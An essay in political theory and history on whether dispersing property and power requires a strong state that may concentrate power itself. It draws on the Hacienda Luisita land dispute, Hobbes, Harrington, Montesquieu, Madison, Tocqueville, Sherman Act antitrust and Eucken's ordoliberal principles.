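# Does dispersing power require a strong state, and can that state concentrate power itself?

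## Why dispersing power seems to require power

Dispersing power means spreading property, force, information or authority among many holders who can act independently of one another. Liberal and constitutional writers have long favored this, arguing that people who depend on one landlord or ruler for everything cannot refuse him anything. Many of them also concluded that power stays dispersed only if a state keeps it so. But such a state must be stronger than any landlord or company it breaks up, and it is not obvious who would then restrain the state. People have debated this problem in relation to land, industrial cartels, large fortunes and, recently, the companies that train the most advanced AI models.

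Hacienda Luisita, a sugar estate in the Philippine province of Tarlac, illustrates most of the difficulty of dispersing power. In 1957 its Spanish owners offered the 6,443-hectare estate for sale, but only together with their controlling interest in its sugar mill. According to the history set out in a July 2011 judgment of the Supreme Court of the Philippines, the buyer was a company controlled by Jose Cojuangco Sr. and his group, so one family had both the land and the mill. By the late 1980s the family seems to have had a militia too. *Mendiola Massacre* (2004), published by Bulatlat, a left-wing news site that sides with the farm workers, describes a "yellow army" of about 300 men with Israeli and British training. Bulatlat's *Confessions of a Yellow Armyman* (2005), the story of a former member, dates the force to 1986. *The "Rambo Mystique"* (van der Kroef, 1990) reports a similar charge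 by the former defence minister Juan Ponce Enrile, who complained of the "family army" of President Corazon Aquino, Cojuangco's daughter. Enrile was her political opponent, so he is not a neutral witness either.

The people who work such an estate would struggle to end the arrangement themselves. About 35,000 people lived in ten of Luisita's villages, by Bulatlat's count, and the hospital, the church and even the two union offices stood in an eleventh, next to the mill. A worker who defies the family risks losing both his job and his home. Even if he got his own plot, he would still need the mill, because cane spoils soon after cutting. The armed men also make every complaint more dangerous. Acting together would help, but each worker does better if his neighbours take the risk, and the family can pay some of them to stay out of it.

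Luisita's workers did organise, and in November 2004 they went on strike. Four days into the strike, the labour department took jurisdiction over the dispute. GMA News' *How a workers strike became the Luisita massacre* reports that this order cleared the legal way for troops to end the strike. Seven protesters died near the mill gate. Even after a court victory in 2011, the farm workers' organisations were fighting each other. VERA Files' *Infighting among Hacienda Luisita farmers deepens after SC victory* describes a farmers' leader whose former co-chairman had founded two rival groups, one of which the leader associated with the Cojuangcos.

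The remaining option was outside help, which in practice meant the Philippine state. The state had been involved from the beginning. A state pension insurer lent Cojuangco 5.9 million pesos on condition that he resell the land at cost to its tenants, "should there be any". The central bank eased his dollar loan on the understanding that small farmers would have the land within ten years, as Stephanie Dychiu recounts in *Hacienda Luisita's past haunts Noynoy's future*. The deadline passed in 1967. The family maintained that nobody qualified for the land because the estate had only hired labourers, not tenants.

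The government wrote letters for eleven years and then sued in May 1980. By then President Ferdinand Marcos had declared martial law, and his chief rival was Benigno Aquino Jr., Corazon's husband. The Supreme Court notes that people took the suit as a political message to Aquino's family. On December 2, 1985, a trial court ordered the company to surrender the estate. The next day Corazon Aquino, by then a widow, announced her run for president. She took office in February 1986. In 1988 her government's lawyers moved to withdraw the case, and a new land law let corporate landowners give their workers shares instead of land.

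If Marcos had stayed in office and carried out the judgment, the farm workers would have bought their plots from a ministry that answered to him. He ruled by decree and had left the estate alone while that suited him. He could have evicted the workers, as the old landlord could, and the landlord as well. To beat a family with land, a mill and armed men, an outside power needs more force, better records and people who can keep the mill running, and it keeps all of these after the family has gone.

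A state may also choose not to disperse local power. In Maguindanao, a province in the southern Philippines, the Ampatuan family committed killings and other abuses for two decades with the support of government forces and officials, according to Human Rights Watch's *Philippines local ruling family's abuses implicate government* (2010). "You got yourself killed for daring to say 'no'", a member of the family's militia says in Human Rights Watch's *They Own the People*. In November 2009, a massacre attributed to the family left 58 people dead. The Militias Guidebook describes the clan as an ally of successive national governments against Moro separatists, with official auxiliary units inside its militia, so the national government had an interest in keeping local power concentrated.

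### The two claims

Cases like these suggest that dispersal of power does not last without a strong state, and that the capacity to enforce dispersal can itself concentrate power. People often mistakenly offer one of these claims as a refutation of the other, but a strong state can be both indispensable and dangerous. James Madison recognized both in 1788 when he wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed and must then be made to control itself.

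If dispersal needs a strong state, then land or industry that has been broken up should become concentrated again wherever the enforcer (the body that breaks them up, usually a state or one of its agencies) is weak or loses interest. Small holdings that survived for generations under a weak state would count against the claim. Plagues and inheritance customs sometimes scatter property without anyone ordering it, but this doesn't contradict the claim, which is about what happens to the property afterwards.

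If enforcement concentrates power, we would expect governments to later use the registries and police forces they built against landlords to go after newspapers and unions. We would also expect enforcement to spare the ruler's friends, and rulers to be harder to remove after a reform than before it. Governments that broke up large holdings, then lost an election and left office would be evidence against the claim. A single case is enough to show that a state can concentrate power this way, so it is more useful to ask how often this happens and under what conditions. Whether a state can disperse power without concentrating it in itself depends on whether it can be strong enough to discipline any one powerholder but still weak enough for the powerholders together to stop it.

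### What makes a state strong

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions: to tax, gather information, enforce law and keep order. A strong state has a lot of this capacity. A large state may not, because a government can employ many people and still fail to get its orders obeyed in the provinces. The Philippines in the late 1980s had 165,000 regular troops and a constitution that told the government to dismantle private armies. In 1988 President Aquino ordered the armed forces to disband the country's vigilante groups. Within hours, by van der Kroef's account, protests from field commanders and provincial politicians led her defence secretary to issue a "clarification" that only "scalawags" would have to go. Many of the armed bands continued under official names, through a clause that allowed their conversion to regular forces. Officials estimated that civilians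 held at least 628,000 firearms, licensed and unlicensed.

A strong state can also be a restrained one. In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power that are often conflated. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Mann illustrates the difference with Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who can have anyone beheaded if they are at hand but has little power over people out of her sight. A modern tax office cannot order executions, but it knows what nearly everyone earns and collects tax at source.

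Despotic power and reach vary independently, which gives four combinations. Medieval European kingdoms were low on both. Mann estimates that in the twelfth century even the strongest took less than 2 percent of the national product, and they governed through magnates, clergy and towns, which supplied the means of governing and kept control of them. The Roman empire was high on despotic power and low on reach. The emperor's power was in principle almost unlimited, but an army could march less than 100 miles without outside supplies, so he too ruled through local notables. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came close to being high on both. Today's capitalist democracies have enormous reach and little despotic power, because voters can dismiss their leaders and courts can overrule them. Mann calls this type "bureaucratic". He adds that Britain, with little despotic power, mobilised its society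 for the Second World War more fully than Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union did. This is some evidence, though from only one war, that restraint need not reduce a state's capacity.

A district like Luisita can be compared to the feudal estates that Mann calls "mini-states" because they took over justice and the raising of soldiers from weak states. Only a state with infrastructural power can routinely reach into such a place. But Mann also thinks that capitalist democracies are strong against individuals and marginal groups and weak against dominant ones, and that more than a century of growing reach had not curbed the power of the capitalist class. If he is right, a state's capacity alone does not disperse power. A restrained state can reach the estate but may be unwilling to act against the landowners, since they are among the people it has to negotiate with, whereas an unrestrained state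 can take the estate without negotiating.

Mann's account of how despotism arises explains how an enforcer could come to concentrate power itself. Groups in society give resources to a central state because they need something only a centre can do well, such as organising defence. The state then has permanent staff, can decide quickly and can concentrate its resources on any single group, even if all the groups together have far more. Those who set it up lose control of it.

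Mann argues that for most of history, states lost control of their land, taxes and techniques as officials and generals took them into private hands. He concludes that great private fortunes normally owed a good deal to the break-up of successful despotic states. This counts against the idea that private property and the state are natural opposites, and it gives some support to the view that a decaying state leaves concentrated power behind it. Writing in 1984 with the Soviet Union in mind, Mann left open whether this still happened once industrial states could monitor their own provincial agents.

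### Property, branches and localities

"Spreading power" can mean three different things. Dispersing property changes who owns things. Dividing government splits one authority into branches, usually a legislature, an executive and courts. Devolving authority moves decisions from the centre to provinces or towns. A society can have any one of these without the others, and Philippine history has an example of each.

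About a month after declaring martial law in 1972, with no rival branch to stop him, Marcos decreed that tenants on private rice and corn land could buy their plots or move to fixed rents. The decree dispersed property under an undivided government, although it left out sugar estates and much else. The 1987 constitution divided power among branches of government, but Luisita still had one owner. Aquino issued the share option by executive order on July 22, 1987, six days before her power to legislate passed to the new Congress, which then put a similar option into its own land law. Authority also moved from Manila to the Autonomous Region in Muslim Mindanao, but in Maguindanao, which PCIJ's *Inconceivably horrific* (2010) places in that region, a single clan ended up holding it.

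Counting property holders can also mislead. Under Luisita's share plan, the farm workers were to receive about a third of the company over thirty years. In a government referendum in October 1989, 5,117 of 5,315 voters chose shares and 132 chose land. The family had a practical argument for shares, since dividing 4,915.75 hectares among 6,296 workers would have given each 0.78 hectares, according to GMA News. The plan nominally gave thousands of people property, but it didn't give them independence, the part of the definition that matters, because a third of the shares cannot outvote the other two thirds. The vote is also hard to interpret because the voters' landlord was both their employer and the president's family.

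### The impartial legal state

An impartial legal state acts through general, public rules, applies them alike to friends and opponents, and submits to review by courts. This idea is narrower than good government. In *What is Quality of Government* (2005), the political scientists Bo Rothstein and Jan Teorell hold that a democracy runs on two opposite norms: people may be as partisan as they like in choosing representatives and policies, but the officials who carry out those policies must be impartial. In a later version of the theory, under the same title, they treat this impartiality as distinct from democracy, the rule of law and effectiveness. A capable, elected state could still enforce its land law only against the opposition.

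This is more or less what happened at Luisita. The government's legal claim hardly changed between 1967 and 1988. The state neglected it, pressed it against the family of the ruler's rival, won, and dropped it after a member of that family became president. Enforcement of this kind concentrates power even when it breaks up estates, because every landowner learns that his property depends on his standing with the ruler. He then has good reason to win the ruler over or to capture the agency, bringing it under the control of the interests it should restrain. If the rule applies to every estate above a certain size, loyalty doesn't protect a landowner, and the ruler gains much less from enforcing it. Much of the case for a strong state that disperses power therefore depends on the state enforcing its rules impartially.

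General wording does not make a law impartial. The share option was open to every corporate landowner in the country, and the president's own relatives were among the first to use it. Their plan needed approval from a council that, as Dychiu notes, the president had given herself the power to chair. There is some evidence that impartiality does good. *The Impact of Quality of Government as Impartiality* draws on a poll of public administration scholars covering 52 countries and finds that impartial institutions affect trust and economic growth. But the comparison relies on experts' opinions, and it does not explain how a country gets such institutions while a few families own most of its important assets.

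That last problem is nearly circular. Officials who can treat the largest owners like anybody else must already be fairly independent of them, which presupposes some of the dispersal that the officials are supposed to bring about. But it does not seem to be completely circular. In November 2011, forty-four years after the original deadline, the Supreme Court ordered the family's company to distribute the land to the farm workers while Corazon Aquino's son was president, as VERA Files' *Unrest in Hacienda Luisita looms anew* reports.

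## Sovereignty, property and divided government, 1651 to 1900

In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 near the end of England's civil wars, Thomas Hobbes argued that every state needs a sovereign, one person or assembly with final authority, and that nobody can safely divide or limit this authority. On this influential view, a court that can order a sitting president's family to give up its land is a sign that the state is falling apart.

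Hobbes argues that people love liberty for themselves and dominion over others, so they keep the peace only under a power that can overawe them all. If two bodies share that power, they will eventually disagree about something important, and with nobody above them to settle the dispute, they can only fight. He concludes that "powers divided mutually destroy each other". His example is a monarchy in which an assembly raises the money, one man commands the army, and laws need the consent of the assembly, the commander and a third body. Hobbes calls this three factions rather than one government. He blames the fall of the Roman republic on the same defect, since neither the Senate nor the people claimed the whole power.

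Putting the law above the sovereign doesn't help, in his view. A sovereign who has to obey the law needs a judge who can punish him. That judge is then the real sovereign and needs a judge in turn, and so on without end.

Hobbes disliked concentrated private power too. His list of a state's diseases includes monopolies that gather public money in a few hands, towns rich enough to raise an army, and popular men like Julius Caesar. He compares corporations, which he considers small states inside the large one, to worms in a man's entrails. He argues that subjects can exclude each other from their property but not the sovereign, who could not defend them if they were free to refuse him money. The sovereign therefore has the motive and the right to break up any landlord's estate or company. Hobbes's theory of how to disperse private power is quite complete, but it includes nothing to restrain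 the sovereign.

The argument about judges is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that only a superior can impose restraint. Two bodies might restrain each other even if neither is superior, because each controls something the other needs, such as taxes or soldiers. Hobbes would answer that England had just tried this and got a war. But that is a claim about how often such arrangements fail, and almost all his evidence consists of failures. By the traditional dates, Rome had been a republic for more than 370 years before the first of the seditions he mentions.

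John Locke took up the other problem, what happens to the subjects once one body has all the force. He published his *Second Treatise of Government* in 1689, after William and Mary had taken the English throne. *A Political Treatise for the Ages* describes it as a refutation of the absolutist tendencies of the two previous kings. Locke's premise is that power doesn't improve anyone's character, so a man who would be insolent in the woods of America would probably be no better on a throne. An absolute ruler has the same passions as his subjects, but he also has an army, and they have no one to appeal to against him. Locke concedes that such rulers provide courts for disputes between subjects, but he compares this to a farmer keeping his working animals from hurting one another because they bring him profit. In section 93 he concludes that people who submit to an absolute ruler for protection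 from their neighbours take care to avoid polecats and foxes, but "are content, nay, think it safety, to be devoured by lions".

Locke's argument shows that a ruler can do more harm than any one neighbour, but not that he will do more harm than all of them in a civil war, which was Hobbes's comparison. Someone living under the Ampatuans in Maguindanao might reasonably have preferred a distant absolute ruler. Locke would have a collective body make the laws and live under them, with the majority deciding, because a society that waited for unanimity would break up at once. But he gives this majority all the power that society's purposes require, so a minority it mistreats is not obviously better off than the king's subjects were. His last resort is popular resistance, which brings back the war Hobbes wanted to prevent.

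### Harrington's cap on estates

James Harrington, in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), had already asked who would feed the army of Hobbes's sovereign. Hobbes had written that agreements are only words unless a sword backs them. Harrington replied that a sword is only cold iron without a hand to hold it, and that this hand is an army, which "is a beast that has a great belly, and must be fed". In a farming country, landowners are the ones who can feed it, so in the long run the form of government follows the distribution of land.

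Harrington argues that if one man owns about three-quarters of the land, the government is an absolute monarchy, as in Turkey. If the nobles and clergy own that much, the government is a mixed monarchy, as in Spain or Poland. If ownership is so widely spread that no small group outweighs the rest, it is a commonwealth. In his view, force can sustain a government that doesn't match the distribution of land, but not for long. The worst case is an even split of land between nobles and people, because the two sides fight until one has ruined the other.

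A republic therefore has to fix the distribution of land by law, or it will lose its form of government when the distribution changes. Oceana is a thinly disguised England, and its "agrarian" law caps estates at £2,000 a year in revenue. The law works mostly through inheritance and leaves living owners alone. An owner above the cap who has several sons must divide the land among them, equally or nearly so, while an only son inherits everything. Nobody below the cap may buy enough land to rise above it. A daughter's marriage portion may not exceed £1,500 unless she is an heiress. Anyone convicted of holding more than the law allows forfeits the excess to the state. The law's main opponent in the book, Lord Philautus, is heir to £10,000 a year and has four younger brothers, so each of the five would get £2,000.

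Harrington reckons that the whole territory amounts to 5,000 lots of this size, which implies a total revenue of £10 million a year. The minimum number of owners is the total divided by the cap:

£10,000,000 ÷ £2,000 = 5,000

He then argues that even if only 5,000 people ended up owning the land, they would have no reason to change the system. To abolish the cap, they would have to agree to rob one another. A king would live at their expense, and excluding the common people would spoil the militia.

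Philautus makes six objections to the cap on land. One is that Machiavelli blamed the ruin of Rome on quarrels over such a law. The commonwealth's founder, whom Harrington calls the Lord Archon, answers that Rome fell because it lacked one. He says that by the end, Crassus thought no senator rich unless he could pay for an army. Philautus also objects that a cap would discourage industry, and the Archon answers that it applies only to land and leaves fortunes in money unlimited.

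That last answer exposes a major weakness in the scheme. Harrington believed that money was too mobile to support lasting political power, except in places like Holland and Genoa that lived by trade. Most rich countries have since become more like Holland. The minimum of 5,000 owners also applies only after the old estates have been split, and a run of only sons could keep one whole for generations. Nor do the 5,000 have to act together. Harrington's argument gives 3,000 of them no reason not to combine and rob the other 2,000, since they would be robbing somebody else.

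Someone also has to enforce the cap. The Archon proposes a new land survey, which he admits needs "an authority which may be better able to bow men" to consent than his own council. He leaves it to Parliament, whose members serve for three years and must then stay out for three. An introduction to the book from the Online Library of Liberty claims that Oceana did not need a tax-funded standing army that a monarch could use to intimidate citizens. The book's last part seems to contradict this. The Archon resigns, and the grateful Senate and people make him Archon for life, with £350,000 a year, 175 times the cap on land. They also give him 12,000 soldiers, paid from a monthly tax for three years, to protect the commonwealth against "dissenting parties". He must command them with the advice of a council. If the dissent lasts more than three years, the army stays on and the dissenters pay for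 it.

Harrington openly described what the enforcer would gain. In Marpesia, his name for Scotland, the cap is only £500. The Archon explains that it will break a nobility under whom the country is impossible to govern, and give land to the common people, which "makes your protection necessary to their security". Harrington counts this in the law's favour. But a farmer who fears losing his plot if the government falls is in a weak position to oppose it, and Luisita's workers would have been in much the same position if they had bought their land from Marcos.

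### Checks between offices

Montesquieu thought Harrington had overlooked something better in front of him, the English constitution. *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, Book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), is less about who owns the land than about how public offices restrain one another.

Montesquieu argues from experience that everyone who has power tends to abuse it and to push it as far as it will go. Even virtue needs limits, so power has to check power. A ruler who both makes and executes the laws can make tyrannical ones in order to execute them tyrannically. If he also judges cases, he can ruin any citizen he likes. The three powers therefore belong in different hands. Venice had separate councils to legislate, execute and judge, but their members all came from the same body of nobles, so he considered them almost a single power.

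Much of the detail in Montesquieu's scheme depends on the difference between making a decision and cancelling someone else's. The king can veto laws but not write them. The nobles have their own chamber, but on taxes they can only reject what the people's representatives propose. The legislature grants money and control of the forces for a year at a time, because an executive with permanent funds and a permanent command would no longer depend on it. It can also examine how ministers have carried out the laws and punish them. But it can't halt executive action already under way. Rome's tribunes had that power, and Montesquieu thinks it did great damage.

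Montesquieu also deals with the army, which Harrington had left in the Archon's hands. He argues that it has to answer to the executive because soldiers despise assemblies. To stop the executive from using it against the public, he wants either an army of propertied citizens who enlist for a year or a standing force that lives among the people and that the legislature can disband at any time.

His story of the decemvirs shows why he went to such lengths. In the fifth century BC, Rome's plebeians demanded fixed laws, and the patricians gave way only after long resistance. Because the two classes' interests were almost impossible to reconcile, the Romans suspended all other magistrates and gave ten men complete power to write the laws. The ten stopped summoning either the Senate or the people and ruled as cruelly as the last king had. They fell only when the death of a young woman, Virginia,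 turned the city against them. The Romans had needed an exceptional authority to settle a conflict between classes, and they had no ordinary way to take that authority back.

The drawback of Montesquieu's system is that it may not do very much. He admits that its three powers should naturally settle into "repose or inaction", but replies that human affairs will force them to move together. That seems more like a hope than an argument. If every major group can block changes, the existing distribution of property is fairly safe, and Montesquieu gives the nobles their own chamber partly so that they can block popular measures against them. Harrington's agrarian law would have had little chance of passing under such a system. Destutt de Tracy, in *A Commentary and Review of Montesquieu's "Spirit of Laws"*, makes the opposite objection, that no distribution of powers can secure liberty while one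 person holds too many of them. A hereditary king who has a veto and commands the army does seem to hold too many.

The American constitution of 1787 had neither a king nor a hereditary chamber, so its defenders had to explain how offices would check one another without separate social classes behind them. James Madison, like Harrington, began with property. *Federalist 10*, a newspaper essay of November 1787, lists the landed, manufacturing, mercantile and monied interests that inevitably arise in civilised nations, and says that regulating them is the main task of modern legislation. Yet legislators constantly judge their own causes, which no one should do. When they vote on debts, for example, the creditors and debtors among them are both parties and judges.

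Madison calls the danger faction, which *Federalist 10* defines as a number of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a shared passion or interest against the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community. Other citizens can usually outvote a minority faction, but a majority faction can pass laws that serve its own interest.

Madison's remedy is a large territory under elected representatives. A small society contains few interests, so one of them will often be a majority, and its members can easily organize. In a large society with many interests, any majority has to be a coalition of groups that want different things. If most voters in one state grow sugar, they control its government, but in a union of thirteen states they are one group among dozens. A national government that no single interest dominates is better able to control all of them, which is the first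 half of Madison's requirement.

*Federalist 51*, from February 1788, argues that the government must also be obliged to control itself. It makes elections the primary control but holds that experience has shown the need for others. It proposes giving the people in each branch the constitutional means and personal motives to resist the other branches. Madison wrote that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." For example, a senator has less power if the president can ignore the Senate, so even a selfish senator has a reason to defend it.

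This assumes that politicians identify with their offices, but they often identify with their parties. A legislator whose party holds the presidency may do better by helping the president than by resisting him. Also, the safeguards in *Federalist 51* are meant to stop one branch from absorbing the powers of the others, and they wouldn't prevent all the branches from gaining power together. A large territory makes oppressive majorities harder to assemble, but it also makes it harder to assemble a majority to break up a concentration of private power.

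Slavery is probably the hardest case for Madison's design. Slaveholders used Congress, the courts and the state governments to protect their power over the people they enslaved, who eventually numbered about four million, and they kept that power for 76 years under the new constitution. Ending slavery took a civil war and a much stronger national government. Hobbes could fairly have said he predicted this. But that government also held an election in 1864, during the war, that it might have lost.

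### The bodies between subject and crown

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831, thought that liberty depended at least as much on intermediary institutions, the bodies between citizen and state such as churches, unions, firms and towns, as on the government itself. He was struck by how readily Americans formed associations, for trade and religion but also for purposes he considered futile. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, an essay that applies his ideas to the governance of AI, explains why he thought this mattered. Each association has authority over only part of a person's life, and most people belong to several, so someone treated badly by one can turn to another. If these bodies disappear, people still need what they provided, and the state will provide it instead. Tocqueville expected its power to be "absolute, minute, regular,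 provident, and mild". It might never need to coerce anyone, because citizens would gradually lose the habit of acting for themselves.

Tocqueville didn't think moving power to small communities was enough to protect people, since a self-governing community can still oppress its members through pressure to conform. The protection comes from the overlap between institutions.

Tocqueville's *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856) describes the opposite process in France. Over several generations the kings had transferred the work of governing from nobles, towns and parishes to the royal council and its provincial agents, the intendants. The nobles kept their titles and tax exemptions but had little left to govern. Louis XIV abolished free town elections in 1692 and put the offices up for sale. By the eighteenth century a parish that wanted to repair its church roof needed a decree from the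 council. The old bodies still existed but had lost their functions, and after 1789 they could offer little resistance. The new rulers abolished the monarchy but soon rebuilt its central administration in a stronger form.

This history is awkward for anyone who wants a state to disperse power. From a peasant's point of view, much of what the crown did dispersed power, because it stopped the local lord from governing him. But the crown transferred the lord's authority to the intendant, whom nobody in the province could vote out.

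Tocqueville probably exaggerated how centralised France had become. It had about thirty intendants for more than twenty million people, so they must have depended on local notables for most things, much as Mann's Roman emperors did. The bodies that the crown weakened were themselves unequal. Guilds kept outsiders out of their trades, and the nobles' exemptions pushed taxes onto the peasants. Tocqueville also doesn't really explain what protects associations. French towns lost their elections when the king needed money. Luisita's workers had two unions and a church but still depended on the family that owned the land and the mill.

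### Abolishing the enforcer

Pierre-Joseph Proudhon and Peter Kropotkin, two leading nineteenth-century anarchists, concluded that no state could be trusted to disperse power. According to the Cosmos Institute essay, they argued that concentrated power always reproduces itself. If workers take over a state and use it to seize the factories, the officials who run those factories will control what everyone else lives on. Those officials will become a new ruling class, whatever they intended at the start. The anarchists wanted decentralised, self-governing communities instead. They were also suspicious of large-scale industry, because a modern factory puts managers over workers and takes away the workers' control of what they make.

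The essay, which is otherwise hostile to anarchism, grants that the record of twentieth-century communism suggests the anarchists had a point. I think that is right as far as it goes, but communist governments owned industry, banned rival parties and answered to no independent court. Their record is much weaker evidence about a government that breaks up an estate, hands over the titles and then faces an election. The anarchists also need some way to stop a rich or well-armed community from taking over its neighbours. Voluntary agreement won't do that, and a federation that could would need its own forces and courts, which would make it look a lot like a state.

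Karl Marx, who argued with Proudhon in the 1840s, had a different objection, that changing who owns a production process will not decentralise it if the process needs central organisation. A railway has to run to one timetable whether shareholders, the government or the drivers own it. On a smaller scale, dividing up the land at Luisita would have left every grower dependent on whoever ran the mill.

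How much this proves depends on how much central organisation an industry needs, which differs between industries and changes with technology. Whoever coordinates production also need not own it or be impossible to remove. Cane growers, for example, could own a mill jointly and dismiss its manager. Marx wanted the workers to take state power and use it to transform society, after which the state would wither away. The anarchists had warned against this plan, and his objection to Proudhon doesn't answer their warning. If both sides were right, an industrial society can neither split its largest enterprises into workshops nor safely give them all to the state. It would have to leave them in other hands and find some way to limit what their owners can do.

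## Cartels, Weimar and the liberal strong state, 1890 to 1950

By the 1890s some industrial firms had almost as much power over their customers as landlords had over their tenants. German firms usually gained this power by forming cartels, which are agreements among separately owned firms to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. The German economist Walter Eucken thought firms would always be tempted to form them. *Walter Eucken and Ordoliberalism* (Ahlborn and Grave, 2006) quotes at length from a 1949 article in which he asks why three bakers in a thirteenth-century town should compete when they could simply come to an agreement.

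Suppose a loaf costs 8 pfennigs to bake, including a normal living for the baker. If the three bakers each bake 40 loaves a day, the town will buy all 120 only at 8 pfennigs, so none of them earns more than that living. If they agree to bake 20 each, the price rises to 14 pfennigs and each earns an extra 20 × 6 = 120 pfennigs a day. But if one baker secretly goes back to 40 loaves, the price falls only to 12. He earns an extra 40 × 4 = 160 pfennigs, and the other two earn an extra 80 each. All three face this temptation, so the agreement will probably collapse unless somebody can punish cheating.

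German courts enforced cartel agreements. Wood-pulp makers in Saxony had agreed to sell only through a joint office, and when one of them sold directly to customers, their association sued him for the penalty in the contract. He argued that the agreement violated freedom of trade, but on February 4, 1897, the Reichsgericht, the country's highest civil court, upheld the agreement. As a result, according to a history of Eucken's school on the economics website ProMarket, a firm could no longer leave a cartel against the will of the other members, and the cartel could legally damage the business of outsiders. Freedom of contract now protected agreements that stopped people from dealing with whomever they liked.

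Most German economists approved of cartels. They had lived through a long depression between 1873 and 1894 and blamed it on "ruinous" competition. Their argument had some merit. A steelworks that has already paid for its furnaces will keep producing as long as the price covers coal and wages, so a glut can last until many firms are bankrupt. They saw cartels as "children of misery" that steadied the economy.

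According to ProMarket, Germany had about 700 cartels in 1914 and about 2,500 in 1930. These totals are a crude measure of power, since they count a button cartel the same as a coal cartel. The First World War closed borders, which made it easier for national cartels to control what was left of their markets. A 1923 decree let the government act against abuses but left cartels legal. Thousands of German firms remained separately owned, but many of their owners couldn't set their own prices.

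### The American ban

The United States had taken the opposite course. The Sherman Act of 1890 outlawed every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" among the states. An American cartel could not sue a member who cheated, and members who kept the agreement risked prosecution.

A ban on agreements between firms gives them a reason to merge, because a merged firm can coordinate its business without such agreements. The act therefore also made it an offence to monopolise trade. In 1911 the Supreme Court applied it to Standard Oil, which had once refined about 90 percent of the country's oil, and upheld an order splitting the company into 34. Each shareholder received a proportional stake in every successor, so the break-up dispersed control of the business before it dispersed ownership. John D. Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of the old company, now owned about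 a quarter of each new one, and he became richer as their share prices rose.

The case is fairly good evidence that a state can break up a very powerful company without becoming despotic. The government had to prove its case in court, and the president who began the suit, Theodore Roosevelt, had left office before it ended. But the decision came 21 years after the act was passed. The Court also held that the act prohibited only "unreasonable" restraints, which gave judges a lot of discretion. In 1908 it had applied the same act to a hatters' union that organised a boycott. This fits the view that powers created against large owners are later used against other groups, although Congress gave unions some relief in 1914.

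### The Weimar diagnosis

The Germans who turned against cartels did so mainly after seeing how government worked in the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between 1918 and 1933. Several had worked in Berlin in the 1920s, for trade associations or in ministries. Franz Böhm, a lawyer, had been in the economics ministry's cartel department. Alexander Rüstow, an economist and sociologist, worked for the machine builders' association, whose members had to buy their steel from a cartel. In 1933 Böhm, Eucken and another lawyer, Hans Grossmann-Doerth, began working together at the University of Freiburg. They and allies such as Rüstow and the economist Wilhelm Röpke later became known as ordoliberals, after the journal *ORDO* that Eucken and Böhm founded in 1948.

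They thought the Weimar state was large but weak. It ran welfare programmes, arbitrated wages, paid subsidies and set tariffs, but organised interests had divided these powers among themselves. Rüstow made this argument to a meeting of German economists in 1932, in a speech known by the slogan "free economy, strong state". Werner Bonefeld, a political theorist and critic of the school, translates him as saying that the state is "being pulled apart by greedy self-seekers", each of whom takes a piece of its power for his own use. Bonefeld's *Crisis, Free Economy and Strong State* (2015) also quotes Rüstow's alternative, "a state standing where it belonged, above the economy and above the interest groups".

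Eucken described a spiral in which a government that protects one group from falling prices creates trouble for another, which then asks for protection too. Each intervention gives the state more to do and makes it less able to refuse the next request.

This is a problem for Madison, who expected a large number of interests to keep any one of them from dominating. Weimar Germany had many interests, but a group doesn't need to dominate if it can trade favours. Steelmakers can support a tariff on grain in return for one on steel, and both they and the grain growers gain at the expense of people who buy bread and machines. The Weimar case also fits Mann's view that democratic states with great reach are weak against dominant groups.

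The ordoliberals were less convincing about who was to blame. Bonefeld (2016) reports in *Authoritarian Liberalism* that in 1932 Eucken attributed the state's decline to democratisation and wrote of the "chaotic force of the masses". Yet the court had upheld cartel contracts in 1897, when Germany was a monarchy whose ministers did not answer to parliament, and the country had hundreds of cartels before the war. Mass democracy may have added workers' demands to those of industry and agriculture, but it didn't start the state's decline.

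### Shaping forms and leaving the process alone

Rüstow wanted the state to intervene in the economy by helping people and firms adapt to changes that the market was going to force on them anyway, instead of paying them to resist. A government following his advice would retrain workers from a dying industry but would not prop up the industry's prices.

Böhm explained why such a state would want competition. He saw it above all as "the most magnificent and most ingenious instrument of deprivation of power in history", whereas most economists valued it for making firms efficient. A baker who has rivals can't bully his customers, because they can go to another baker. No official has to give him orders or decide how much profit he deserves. Tocqueville's overlapping associations protect people in a similar way. If Luisita's cane growers could have chosen among four mills, the family that owned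 one of the mills would have had much less power over the growers.

But competition doesn't maintain itself, because each competitor would rather be a monopolist. Eucken concluded that firms should be free to decide what to make, how to make it and where to sell it, but not to choose the rules of the market. He summed up the state's role in a lecture quoted in *Alfred Müller-Armack and Ludwig Erhard* (Goldschmidt 2004): "State planning of forms – Yes; state planning and control of the economic process – No!" He used "forms" to mean such things as company law, patent law, the currency and the kinds of contract that courts will enforce. The process is what happens within them, including how much steel a country makes and what it costs. Under this rule, a state can abolish a steel cartel but can't tell the steelworks what to produce.

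In a book published in 1952, two years after his death, Eucken set out seven constitutive principles to establish a competitive order and four regulating principles to correct it where it still goes wrong. The table draws on the summary in *Walter Eucken's Principles of Economic Policy Today* (van Suntum, Böhm and colleagues, 2011).

| Principle | What Eucken meant by it |
|---|---|
| Constitutive: a working price system | Prices come from competition, and no buyer or seller can dictate them |
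| Constitutive: primacy of the monetary order | Stable money comes first, with banks holding reserves for all their deposits |
| Constitutive: open markets | No prohibitive tariffs, and no private tactics for keeping rivals out |
| Constitutive: private property | Owners keep their property, but competition has to limit what they can do with it |
| Constitutive: freedom of contract | People may agree to anything except to restrict competition |
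| Constitutive: liability | Those who control a firm pay for its losses |
| Constitutive: continuity of policy | Firms can predict what the government will do |
| Regulating: monopoly control | An agency dissolves monopolies or supervises them |
| Regulating: income policy | A progressive income tax |
| Regulating: correction of external costs | Firms may not ignore damage to others, such as the destruction of forests |
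| Regulating: correction of abnormal labour supply | The state steps in where falling wages make people work more, which pushes wages down further |

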